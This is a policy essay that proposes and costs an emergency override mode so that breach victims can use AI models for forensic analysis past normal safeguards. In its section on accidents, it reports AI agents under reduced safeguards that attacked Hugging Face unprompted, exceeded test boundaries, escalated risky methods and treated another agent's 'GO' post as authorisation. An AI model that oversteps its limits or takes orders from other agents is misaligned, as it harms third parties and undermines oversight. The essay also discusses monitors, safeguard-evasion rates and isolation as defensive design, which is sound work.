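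Of the hospital safeguards, penalties would transfer least well to AI models. Even frequent checks won't deter a stranger with a throwaway account, who has almost nothing to lose, whereas a nurse can lose a licence for snooping. The warning e-mails that worked so well on hospital staff probably wouldn't deter the stranger either. Penalties would still have some effect on a company that has signed a contract and named its staff.

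The hospital's extra password check and its alert to a superior also work only if the hospital controls its own systems. An intruder in the freight company's network may already know the password, and can read or delete the alert. Sealed emergency accounts are more secure against such an intruder because their login details are kept in a locked cabinet, which can't be opened over the internet.

### Emergency administrator accounts

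Many companies already keep emergency accounts for their cloud systems. Microsoft Entra ID, for example, controls who can log in to a company's software, and if its administrators get locked out, they can't let anyone else in. Microsoft advises companies to create two or more emergency accounts and use them only when the normal administrative accounts won't work. It recommends "cloud-only" accounts, which don't depend on the company's own login servers.

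An older version of Microsoft's guidance describes splitting the password for an emergency account into two or three parts, writing them on separate pieces of paper and locking them in fireproof safes in different places, so a thief would have to open every safe. It also tells companies to notify other administrators when somebody signs in to the account, which would expose a thief who used it.

These accounts become unreliable if nobody tests them. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* calls for a test every quarter and new credentials every 90 days, or immediately after a change of staff. Otherwise a company may find out in a crisis that the credentials have expired or that the alerts don't work.

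Microsoft once let emergency accounts skip multi-factor authentication, but Practical 365, a site for Microsoft administrators, reports that these accounts are no longer exempt. An AI provider should also require multi-factor authentication for emergency access, since an intruder is most likely to be trying passwords during an emergency.

Two features of these accounts would work badly for an AI provider. The accounts carry the Global Administrator role, which gives very broad powers, while a responder only needs the model to answer a few more kinds of question. They also belong to no particular person, and a provider needs to know who is making a request to decide whether to believe it.

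### Enrolment before any incident

A company could enrol by registering its internet domains, the outside firm it would call in a breach, and several emergency contacts, each with a phone number and a physical security key. The provider would check the company's identity as it does for standing access, but would unlock nothing until an emergency.

This dormant enrolment is safer than standing access, because a thief who steals the company's API keys when there is no emergency gets only an account with the usual safeguards. The provider could therefore accept companies that don't yet meet every login condition for standing access. Dormant enrolment would suit the freight company, which has no daily use for relaxed safeguards.

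Enrolling in advance means doing paperwork for a disaster that may never come, and many small companies won't do it. A provider could get more of them to enrol by offering it when a business buys its plan, since an administrator is already entering the company's details. Doing the checks early also helps because defenders are often short of time, money and the capacity to verify anything during an incident, as the security company Forescout points out.

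Two contacts are too few if both must approve. If each has a 30% chance of being unreachable on a given night, independently of the other, the company could open the mode on only 49% of nights. Registering more contacts and letting any two of them approve would raise this to 78% with three contacts and 97% with five. A quarterly test, in which two contacts open the mode on a harmless sample, would show whether the contact numbers and keys still work.

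### Opening it from outside the network

One contact would request the mode and another would approve it. Each would use a security key and a phone or computer that had never joined the company's network. Requiring two people would stop a lone insider, or an intruder who had taken over one account. The provider would also notify every other contact, so the company would find out if an intruder opened the mode.

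The provider could stop there, which would cost it little and take minutes. A stricter version adds a call from the provider to a number registered before the breach. That check would have protected Discord from the impostor who used a police officer's hacked account. Someone must be available to make the call at any hour, and staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time employees after allowing for holidays and illness. A large provider can afford this, and the call seems worth requiring.

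The responder also needs a clean device for the analysis, because an intruder on the responder's laptop could read every answer or ask the model their own questions. At Hugging Face, according to noze, the agent got onto the company's private network and could reach 181 devices. It may not have controlled them, but no responder could have been sure that a work laptop was safe.

The provider could issue new credentials that work only on the registered device and leave the company's existing API keys under the normal safeguards. Anthropic already lets administrators confine verified access to a separate workspace. Its tier for attack testing also requires devices that the organisation controls. That requirement is sensible in normal times but could backfire during a breach, when those devices may be compromised.

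### Confirmation by a third party

An intruder can also prove that a breach happened, so a third party is useful for confirming that the person asking for access speaks for the victim. This could be an incident response firm on retainer, the company's insurer, the police, or a national response team (the public body that coordinates help after cyberattacks).

Response teams have long vouched for each other. Aspen Digital traces their network to the late 1980s, when Carnegie Mellon University set up the first coordination centre and other organisations copied it. Several of them later launched FIRST, a forum that links the teams. Anthropic already accepts full FIRST membership as evidence when a testing firm applies for its Red Team tier. Membership is evidence about the firm in general, but an emergency mode would need someone to vouch for a single request.

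OpenAI has some of the necessary relationships. It told governments in April that it wanted to "plug into the structures" they already use for incident response, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). It also supplies models to NATO's communications agency, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. Neither arrangement commits anyone to respond to an emergency call about a freight company.

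A national team may have no one free at night to confirm an emergency, and some victims don't want to tell a government about a breach straight away. A retained firm answers faster but wants its client to have access, so its confirmation is slightly weaker evidence. For an enrolled company, a reasonable compromise is to open the mode after two approvals and close it after 12 hours unless a third party has confirmed the emergency.

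### What the mode unlocks

The mode should cover analysis of evidence that the responder supplies. The model could explain commands, decode scripts and hidden traffic, build a timeline, list the machines and credentials involved, and write rules to detect the same activity elsewhere. It would still block new exploits, improvements to malware and any action against a live system. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy similarly allows incident response and malware analysis provided that the work doesn't enable real-world harm or target live systems.

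Export law already distinguishes incident response from the supply of attack tools. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added tools for creating and controlling "intrusion software" to its control list. Security researchers objected that the rules could stop them from sharing details of attacks across borders. In 2017 the members exempted technical information exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", but still required licences to export the attack tools themselves. A responder can therefore explain an exploit to a victim's repair team in another country without a licence.

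The United States adopted the controls in a 2021 rule, with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. The exception is more lenient in some cases towards "digital artifacts", meaning software or information found on a system that shows somebody has compromised it. An emergency mode should accept similar material. An exporter can't use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient will use the item against a system without its owner's permission.

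These rules offer a provider a good definition, but they work because an exporter usually knows the recipient and risks prosecution, and neither is true of a classifier. An attacker could paste in their own unfinished malware and call it evidence. The provider can make that harder by checking whether the machine names in the logs match the company's registered domains, and by refusing to say why malware fails or whether antivirus software would detect it. A careful attacker could forge the logs, though this takes more work than typing a false story.

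Even an explanation without code can be useful to an attacker, so the model might describe a captured password-stealing script and list the addresses it contacts, but not return a clean copy that runs. It should still be allowed to write some code. Hugging Face had to reproduce the agent's scrambling method to read its traffic, and a program that decodes evidence is much less dangerous than the malware that produced it.

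A narrow scope also leaves some needs unmet. The freight company's responder couldn't use the mode to test whether the intruder's way in still works. They would have to patch or disconnect the server without that test, or wait for standing access.

The model's trained refusals could remain after the provider relaxes the classifier, so the provider would need to test the emergency setting on real incident evidence before offering it.

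The July intrusion is another reason to keep the mode narrow. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says its models were running with reduced safeguards when they got past the controls meant to isolate them. An emergency mode also reduces safeguards, and it does so while the model reads text from an attacker who may have planted instructions in it. The model should therefore read the evidence in an environment with no route to the internet or to the company's network. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Such training should help, but the provider still needs to isolate the model.

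### Expiry and live monitoring

Hugging Face's analysis took hours, while many investigations last weeks. Access that expires after four hours would tightly limit an impostor but might interrupt a long analysis. A one-week limit would be convenient but would give an impostor access for just as long. One day seems a good starting point, with two renewals that each require new approvals.

Opening the mode could also automatically submit an application for standing access. Anthropic currently aims to answer applications within two days, so the applicant would usually have a decision before the third day ended. The override would then cover the wait without becoming a second, less strict form of permanent access.

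Emergency access must expire automatically. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists "access persistence" and stolen credentials among the main security risks of giving outsiders access to unreleased or restricted models. The paper is about evaluators, but a responder's credentials can also stay active after the response team has stopped work.

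The classifiers would keep running during the session. They would still block the prohibited requests, but they would alert a monitor instead of blocking evidence analysis. If they flagged a third of the roughly 6,280 groups of actions in the Hugging Face case, they would produce more than 2,000 alerts, too many for a person to read. A second model could sort the alerts and pass on only those about actions that seem to fall outside the permitted scope. If it passed on 1%, one employee could read all 21 or so in under two hours, at five minutes each, and pause the session if necessary.

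### Review, sanctions and published counts

A reviewer at the provider should check every activation within a day, to catch any impostor before access is renewed, and finish a full review within a week. For the full review, the reviewer would call a contact at the company who didn't activate the mode and ask whether the breach was real and whether the work matched it.

The provider can realistically review every activation only while activations are rare. Suppose 20,000 companies enrol, 2% of them open the mode in a year, and each review takes ten hours. The reviews would take 4,000 hours a year, or two to three reviewers. If the mode became routine, as overrides did in Norway, and each company opened it ten times a year, the reviews would take about 1,250 people.

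The provider can remove a dishonest company from its programmes, sue it for breach of contract and report it to the police. It could also warn other AI companies, as Kodex does among the recipients of police requests, so that an impostor can't simply move to another provider. A refundable deposit would give a stranger something to lose, but honest victims may struggle to pay it during an attack, and a criminal may use a stolen card.

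Honest mistakes should carry no penalty. A responder who activates emergency mode for what turns out to be a false alarm has done what the company wants, and fear of punishment would make other responders hesitate.

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that identity and use-case checks won't prevent all misuse. Outsiders could judge how much misuse remains if providers published the number of activations, rejected requests, completed reviews and improper uses, along with how long access typically takes to open. The number of reviews is essential because a provider that does few reviews will find few improper uses. Quarterly totals would avoid identifying a particular victim.

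| Part of the mode | Already exists | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Identity and business checks for standing access | Dormant enrolment with emergency contacts |
| Opening | An administrator assigns approved access | Two approvals on outside devices and a phone call |
| Confirmation | Outside credentials count as evidence in some applications | A third party vouches for the particular request |
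| Scope | Tiers that separate defence from attack testing | A narrower setting for supplied evidence |
| Expiry | Providers can withdraw access | Access ends after a day unless renewed |
| Monitoring and review | Data retention and monitoring for misuse | Human review of every activation by a deadline |
| Sanctions | Removal from the programme | Shared warnings among providers |
| Published counts | OpenAI's count of approved organisations | Counts of activations, rejections, reviews and abuse |

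### A victim who never enrolled

The companies that most need an emergency mode are the least likely to have enrolled. Without a registered contact to call, the provider can't tell the freight company's responder from the intruder.

*Keeper Security launches emergency breach response service* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that organisations under attack can skip Keeper's normal buying process and speak to an engineer within minutes. Keeper's product controls who can use privileged accounts, so a criminal who posed as a victim to get it would gain little. An AI provider would be giving out something criminals want, so it can respond as quickly only if it also limits what a criminal could get.

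It could refuse all unenrolled victims, which is simple and safe but leaves the problem where it was. It could instead open the mode after stronger checks:

- The company has been a paying customer for some time, say a year, with ordinary business use.
- The provider reaches a senior employee through a number that it finds itself, in an old contract or a public register.
- A response firm or national team confirms the request before the mode opens, instead of within 12 hours.

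The second check might fail on a Saturday night because nobody answers at head office. A newly hired firm couldn't vouch for much either, since the intruder might have hired it.

A safer option is to give the victim no direct access to the model. The company would upload its evidence, and an approved firm or the provider's own staff would run the analysis and send back a checked report. Anthropic's rules for managed services already allow this, because the customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output. An attacker posing as a victim would learn which addresses a script contacts and which passwords to change, but couldn't steer the model towards something worse. But experts would have to be available at night, and in November some firms were already turning victims away.

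National teams could do part of this work. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposes giving vetted teams in agencies such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, early access to new models in order to strengthen those teams before the models are released. But a team that already has a capable model with relaxed safeguards could also analyse a small company's logs, without the AI provider having to identify the company.

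The upload route might give the freight company a first report on Sunday morning. That is slower than the half hour it would take an enrolled company, but still earlier than a decision on standing access, which would come on Monday night or later.

### Who audits the provider and keeps the logs

A provider reviewing its own decisions would have a reason to call a case harmless if it had let an attacker in, and nobody outside would know if it had turned real victims away. An outside auditor should therefore choose cases from both the approved and the refused requests. If 5% of activations were improper and the auditor recognised every one they saw, a random sample of 60 activations would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one.

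The auditor could also submit staged requests for emergency access, including on a busy night, to test directly whether the provider's staff make the phone call.

In *Democratic governance*, OpenAI supports stronger public institutions and independent assessments of AI developers. Such institutions or assessments could provide a suitable auditor, but giving auditors access is also risky. In April, outsiders reached a restricted Anthropic model through a contractor that evaluated the model. An auditor should read the logs on the provider's premises or on a locked-down system, and doesn't need to use the model in its emergency setting.

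The logs would hold victims' secrets and describe their weak points. There are three main places to keep them:

- **With the provider.** Review is easy, but one break-in at the provider could expose many victims at once.
- **With the customer.** Anthropic plans storage in cloud infrastructure that eligible customers control. This keeps the secrets closer to home, but an intruder who still has access could delete the log, and so could a customer who had lied.
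- **Encrypted, with a divided key.** The provider stores the log but needs a second part of the key, held by an outside body, to read it. This copies the split password in Microsoft's guidance. It is slower, and live monitoring still has to happen before the text is locked away.

The divided key looks best for an emergency mode. If the customer keeps the log instead, the provider should at least store a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that will no longer match the log if anyone alters it. The hash would reveal tampering but couldn't restore deleted entries.

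Software could also replace passwords with labels before storage. It should do this to the model's answers as well as the uploads, because a secret that was scrambled in the evidence may be readable in the answer. The software would still miss some secrets, so the company should revoke every credential that appears in the log. The provider could delete the text 30 days after the review closes and keep only the names, times and findings.

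### The Hugging Face investigation, replayed

Suppose Anthropic had offered this mode in July and Hugging Face had enrolled. There are published times for the intrusion but few for the response. Hugging Face said only that it detected the breach in the week of July 13, so Monday morning is a reasonable guess for the time of detection.

The table also assumes that the team had most of the attack log by Monday morning, and that the model analysed 20 groups of actions in parallel, with each group taking one minute. At that rate, 6,280 groups take about five and a quarter hours.

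| Time (UTC) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, July 11, 22:43 | The agent gains administrator rights over several server clusters | Recorded |
| Monday, July 13, 08:00 | The team connects the alerts and discovers the intrusion | Detection recorded, time assumed |
| 10:00 | The team sends the attack log to Claude, and a safeguard blocks it | Blocks recorded, time assumed |
| 10:10 | One contact requests the emergency mode from a personal phone and another approves | Design |
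| 10:30 | The provider calls a registered number and opens the mode for a day | Design |
| 10:45 | The analysis starts, with stolen credentials first | Assumed |
| 14:14 | The agent takes its last action, after the team has cut its network access | Recorded |
| 16:00 | The model finishes the first full pass | Calculated |
| 22:30 | Deadline for an outside forensic firm to confirm the request | Design; Hugging Face did hire specialists, at an unknown time |
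| Tuesday, July 14, 10:30 | The provider finishes its first review, and two contacts renew the mode | Design |
| Wednesday, July 15, 10:30 | The decision on standing access is due | Today's target, applied to July |

The team could shorten the wait by sorting the log before sending it. According to Fortune (2026), most of the agent's actions failed, so the team could send the successful ones first. Even then, the last part of the log would not have arrived until the afternoon, because the agent was still working.

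How much time an emergency mode would have saved Hugging Face depends on how long the team took to get GLM-5.2 running. If the switch took three hours after the first block, the mode would have saved two and a half hours. If it took until Wednesday morning, the mode would have saved two days, during which any credential the team had missed stayed usable.

In either case, the mode would have opened late. The agent spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to the company's timeline as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, and most of that time had passed by Monday morning. If an alert had woken somebody at 22:43 on Saturday and the mode had opened an hour later, the team would have had more than 38 hours to use the model's answers against an active intruder. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious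 one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. That change would probably have helped more in this incident than an override.

Hugging Face might also have declined to use the mode, since GLM-5.2 kept the stolen credentials on its own systems.

With a different provider, the stored log would have created a conflict of interest. If Hugging Face had opened an emergency mode at OpenAI that Monday, it would have given OpenAI the record of an attack by OpenAI's own models, and neither company would have known. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the connection only on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face for help revoking stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. In such a case, the victim would need its own copy of the log, and someone other than the provider should hold part of the key.

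## Do the benefits outweigh the risk of admitting attackers?

The benefits probably outweigh the risk if the override only lets a model analyse evidence that the responder supplies. Open-weight models can already explain captured scripts and logs to attackers, so this kind of override would help them little. An override that also let the model write new exploits would probably do more harm than good, because the newest hosted models, with their safeguards off, can break into networks that a model from earlier this year could not. No AI company seems to have tried an emergency override, so any estimate relies partly on evidence from real incidents and tests and partly on guesses.

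### An illustrative model

Suppose a provider gets 1,000 requests for emergency access and 5% of them come from attackers. Its checks admit 95% of the defenders and 10% of the attackers. The provider then lets in about 903 defenders and 5 attackers, or roughly 180 defenders for each attacker. These numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation.

Let *B* be the average benefit to an admitted defender and *H* the average extra harm an admitted attacker does. The mode pays if

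*H* ÷ *B* < defenders admitted ÷ attackers admitted

With these numbers, the mode is worth having unless the harm from admitting one attacker is more than about 180 times the benefit of serving one defender. If attackers learn of the mode and send half of the requests, that threshold falls to 9.5 times.

| Change to the starting assumptions | Defenders admitted | Attackers admitted | Break-even ratio |
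|---|---|---|---|
| None | 903 | 5 | About 180 |
| Checks admit only 60% of defenders | 570 | 5 | 114 |
| Checks admit 1% of attackers | 903 | 0.5 | About 1,800 |
| Checks admit 50% of attackers | 903 | 25 | 36 |
| Attackers send 1% of requests | 941 | 1 | About 940 |
| Attackers send 50% of requests | 475 | 50 | 9.5 |

Turning away more honest defenders lowers the total benefit but changes the ratio only modestly. The attackers' share of requests and their success rate affect it far more. The provider can't fully control either, and both rise when attackers keep trying. An attacker with a 10% chance per attempt has a 65% chance of getting in at least once in ten independent attempts, so the provider has to keep a record of whom it has rejected.

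The biggest unknown is *H*. Depending on what the mode unlocks, an admitted attacker might save an hour of work or break into a dozen companies. That range is much wider than any in the table. *H* is also an average, so a rare disaster can account for most of it. If one admitted attacker in a thousand caused $5 billion of damage, that would add $5 million to the average.

### Counting only what the override adds

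A defender who already has standing verified access may gain nothing from an override. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, advises companies to have AI-assisted forensics ready before they need it, get their teams approved for Trusted Access, and practise on their own logs. A company that did all of this would need an override only if its approval had lapsed or its tier didn't cover the work.

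If 40% of the 903 admitted defenders already had suitable access, only about 540 would benefit, and the break-even ratio, still measured against the benefit to each defender helped, would fall from 180 to 108. For defenders without such access, the override mostly covers the wait for a decision on standing access, which Anthropic aims to make within two days. A provider that cut that wait to two hours would remove most of the reason for a separate emergency mode.

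Likewise, an attacker who could have fooled the checks for standing access, or who has stolen an approved account, gains little from the override. It adds harm only where it admits attackers who had no other way to get access, or gives them answers they couldn't get elsewhere.

### What a saved day is worth

In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents went from running code on one server worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours, according to OpenAI's technical account. A responder who understood the first foothold within an hour or two might have confined the damage to a small part of the system. By the next morning, several clusters would have needed rebuilding.

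Faster analysis helps defenders most just before the intruder finds a powerful credential, and nobody knows at the time when that will be. After the intruder has gone, it still helps the company revoke stolen keys sooner but can no longer stop the attack.

A quick answer helps only if somebody acts on it. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that these models are powerful tools for defenders when trusted access comes with rapid prioritisation and an effective process for fixing problems. The paper is mainly about patching vulnerabilities, but the point also applies to breaches. If the freight company's responder gets a list of compromised passwords at midnight and nobody with authority to reset them answers the phone until Monday, the override has helped very little.

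None of this evidence puts a dollar value on the time saved, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a day's head start is worth $100,000 while the intruder is still active and $10,000 afterwards, and that the intruder is still active in a quarter of cases. The average value is then $32,500. If 60% of admitted defenders lack standing access, and the safeguards had blocked something important for half of those, the average benefit per admitted defender is $9,750, or about $10,000.

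### How much an attacker gains over open-weight models

An attacker who can't get into the emergency mode can download a model instead, so *H* depends on the gap between the downloadable model and the one available in emergency mode. Several groups measured that gap in 2026.

In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared open-weight models with closed ones on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and on the networks, about as well as those released seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested GLM-5.2 and judged its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in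 February.

A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in what a model can do. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. The tests included The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The results, from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), were:

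| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Exploits giving full control, out of 41 flaws | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. But it never succeeded on the exploits an attacker would want most, while the closed models succeeded on them about half the time.

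Z.ai then released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits without human help, as Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but all failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but outside tests also found strong attacking ability. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's developer had published but not yet shipped to users. With about $1,000 of computing, it produced an attack that could read users' files when they merely loaded a web page.

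GLM-5.3 is less reliable on long attacks. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses an index that combines several tests and puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of half a year earlier.

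Meanwhile, closed models improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a harder simulated network with stronger defences and no attack route planted by its designers. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both Astra models broke in on every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in July, failed every time. If GLM-5.3 is half a year behind the frontier, it would presumably fail too.

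An attacker who got one of these newest models with no capabilities blocked would therefore gain a great deal, but an emergency mode needn't offer that. If the mode explains captured scripts and builds timelines, we should compare it with an open-weight model doing the same tasks, and GLM-5.2 was already good enough for Hugging Face's team in July. Frontier models are furthest ahead at writing new exploits, which the previous section's design would keep blocking.

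Even if free models are good enough, the override mode is still useful to defenders because it gives them quick access to a model when they haven't had time to set one up. Attackers choose when to start, so they can spend a month renting servers and installing a model before they touch a victim. The freight company's responder finds out on Saturday night that they need a model. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI), so running it takes a server that the company probably doesn't own.

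Real-world evidence about *H* is still limited. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argues that GLM-5.3's release has sped up cyberattacks without causing the disaster some people predicted for a model at the level of Mythos Preview. Finding a flaw is only one step, since an attacker must also lure victims and make use of what they get. Lambert wrote this at the end of October, after a surge of critical vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October", and admits to being nervous about it. A couple of months is also too short to see the effects of undiscovered attacks.

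### Narrow and broad modes compared

The override could be narrow or broad. The narrow version analyses the evidence it is given. The broad version also writes exploits, which would let a responder test whether the intruder's way in still works. Suppose this makes it worth twice as much to a defender.

For the narrow version, suppose an admitted attacker saves some work and does $20,000 more harm than they would have with an open-weight model. For the broad version, suppose the attacker attacks ten companies, the mode raises the chance of success at each by 20 percentage points, and a successful attack costs $2 million. (One BlackCat victim paid about $1.2 million in ransom alone.) The extra harm is then 10 × 0.2 × $2 million, or $4 million.

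| | Narrow mode | Broad mode |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit per admitted defender | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Extra harm per admitted attacker | $20,000 | $4 million |
| Net result per 1,000 requests, 5% from attackers | +$8.9 million | −$2 million |
| Net result per 1,000 requests, 50% from attackers | +$3.8 million | −$190 million |

These figures are only as reliable as the guesses behind them, but the narrow mode has some room for error. Even if half of the requests came from attackers, the harm per attacker could be nearly five times as high as assumed before the mode did more harm than good. The broad mode does slightly more harm than good in the good case and far more in the bad one, and the provider won't know in advance which case it is in. Attackers would also have more reason to seek out the broad mode, which makes the bad case more likely.

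With 400 activations a year, the narrow mode would bring benefits of about $4 million, but staffing it would cost $1.6 million (five people to answer the phone around the clock and three to review cases, at $200,000 each). The victims would get most of the benefit, while the provider would pay the staff and take the blame for any attacker it let in. A provider might therefore decline to offer a mode that was beneficial overall, unless customers or governments helped to pay for it.

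### Accidents that need no impostor

Reduced safeguards can also cause harm when everyone with access is honest. In July, OpenAI's staff were running an authorised test when its models attacked Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI has since disclosed that its models also went beyond their intended boundaries and reached the public internet in tests by two outside partners, again under reduced safeguards. Anthropic found that its models had also breached real systems during evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

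An emergency mode would also relax safeguards, but probably not the ones that mattered most in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged many of the dangerous ones. OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. None of these protections was running in the test, and a provider could keep all of them while relaxing the classifier for a responder.

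The difficulty of the task also contributed. The agents were attempting a benchmark in which 198 of the 898 problems had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those problems made up 93% of the ones they discussed on an improvised message board. The agents rarely gave up, and they tried riskier methods the longer they worked. A breach investigation can also be impossible to complete. If the intruder has erased the logs, there may be no way to find out how they got in, and a persistent model with network access might start testing passwords it found in the evidence.

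The agents also accepted instructions too readily. One agent paused over whether to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. An intruder could plant a similar message in a log. OpenAI is training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, but a provider should still isolate a responder's model.

In the cost-benefit model, this risk applies to every session, not just attackers' sessions. If one session in 10,000 caused an accident costing $10 million, the average cost would be $1,000 a session, or a tenth of the benefit to a defender in the narrow mode. Isolation and monitoring would reduce the risk of accidents, whereas better identity checks would reduce only the harm from impostors.

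### Who should get access, and how easily?

OpenAI wants verified defenders to have wide access. Its April 2026 plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, rejects limiting strong cyber models to "a very small number of approved partners", since attackers won't wait and similar models will spread anyway. OpenAI would instead require stricter vetting and monitoring for more capable or more permissive models. It would reach small hospitals, schools and water utilities through security vendors and other intermediaries, because many of them can't run such models themselves.

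OpenAI makes a similar case in an open letter on its website, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which lists supporting organisations. It asks governments to speed up the expansion of trusted access, starting with essential services that lack staff or money. It also recommends cheaper models for most work and frontier models for the hardest problems. Both documents favour enrolling more defenders in advance, and neither proposes an emergency override. If their plans worked, fewer companies would need one. But so few have enrolled that, for now, most victims would still be outside the programme when attacked.

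Anthropic has been more cautious. In June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers were likely to need the most advanced cyber tools. By then, Anthropic had extended Mythos Preview to roughly 50 initial partners and about 150 more organisations. It said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for general release. A week later, it released Fable 5 with strict classifiers. Its head of product management for research told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative at launch and that some legitimate security work might be diverted.

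The main argument for starting strict is that a provider can loosen a filter later but can't take back an exploit. However, strict filters keep an ability from attackers only until they can get it from another model. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and its researchers judged by September that GLM-5.3 had comparable exploit-building ability. Strict defaults hinder defenders for as long as they are in place, and after a few months the same ability may be freely available to attackers. This argument against strict defaults is strongest for analysis, where open-weight models are already good. It is weaker for the newest exploit-writing abilities, because a half-year delay gives defenders time to find and fix many flaws before attackers get those abilities.

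In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and prominent supporter of open models, draws a different lesson from the Hugging Face case. He accepts guardrails against clearly criminal requests, but would put more effort into making sure people use models responsibly than into making the models themselves safe. He thinks openness makes technology safer, and that open models demonstrably make cyber defence easier. Hugging Face advised other defenders to keep a capable model of their own ready, and its chief executive called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

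Hugging Face's advice is good for any company with the staff and machines to follow it. But Ng overstates how close open models were to catching up with closed ones. Part of the evidence in the letter was the coming release of Kimi K3, which reached step 17, while the best closed models averaged 28.5. That gap hardly matters when a responder is explaining a script, but it could when one is hunting for an unknown flaw.

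Defenders who rely on open-weight models also depend on the models' makers and on governments. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that if the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the American ones that blocked its work. A ban could make using the weights illegal even for a responder who had already downloaded them. An override at an American provider would give companies in that position a useful second option.

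The fourth position, differential access, sets access to each capability according to its risk. The idea comes from *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025), published by the think tank IAPS. IAPS would promote open access to lower-risk capabilities and manage access to medium-risk ones, giving certain defenders priority. Its later memo, *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, adds that developers should limit access to high-risk capabilities that could threaten national security.

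This position fits the results above better than the other three, because the balance of benefit and harm depends heavily on what the mode unlocks. Explaining a log would be in the first group and should need no override once classifiers are accurate enough. Decoding live malware might be in the second, where an emergency mode could speed up managed access. Writing exploits for unpatched software would stay restricted in any emergency. But somebody has to keep re-sorting capabilities, because an answer that only a frontier model could give in April may be available by autumn from a model anyone can download for free.

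### Gatekeeping and the spread of exceptions

Any scheme that verifies people gives power to whoever does the verifying. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes that the launch partners for Anthropic's Project Glasswing included 12 major technology companies, while federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved. Developers also design their programmes without access to classified government information about who is being attacked. According to Axios, organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, which would be hard for a freight company with no lobbyists.

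Starting with large software companies makes sense when a fix to their products protects everyone who uses them, but that reason doesn't apply to an emergency override, which helps one victim at a time. Some of the checks that make an override safer also favour established firms. Requiring a year as a paying customer excludes new businesses, and a firm with a lawyer and a retainer can find a third party to vouch for it at midnight. Providers could publish approvals and waiting times by company size, which would at least show whether small companies were getting through. Those that weren't could get help by sending their evidence to an approved firm.

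Exceptions also tend to spread. Norwegian hospital staff came to use their emergency route for much of their daily work, and an AI provider would face the same pressure from customers who found the override quicker than applying for standing access. Some would ask for the override to cover more over time. The provider might also put less effort into fixing false positives, since anyone who complained could use the override.

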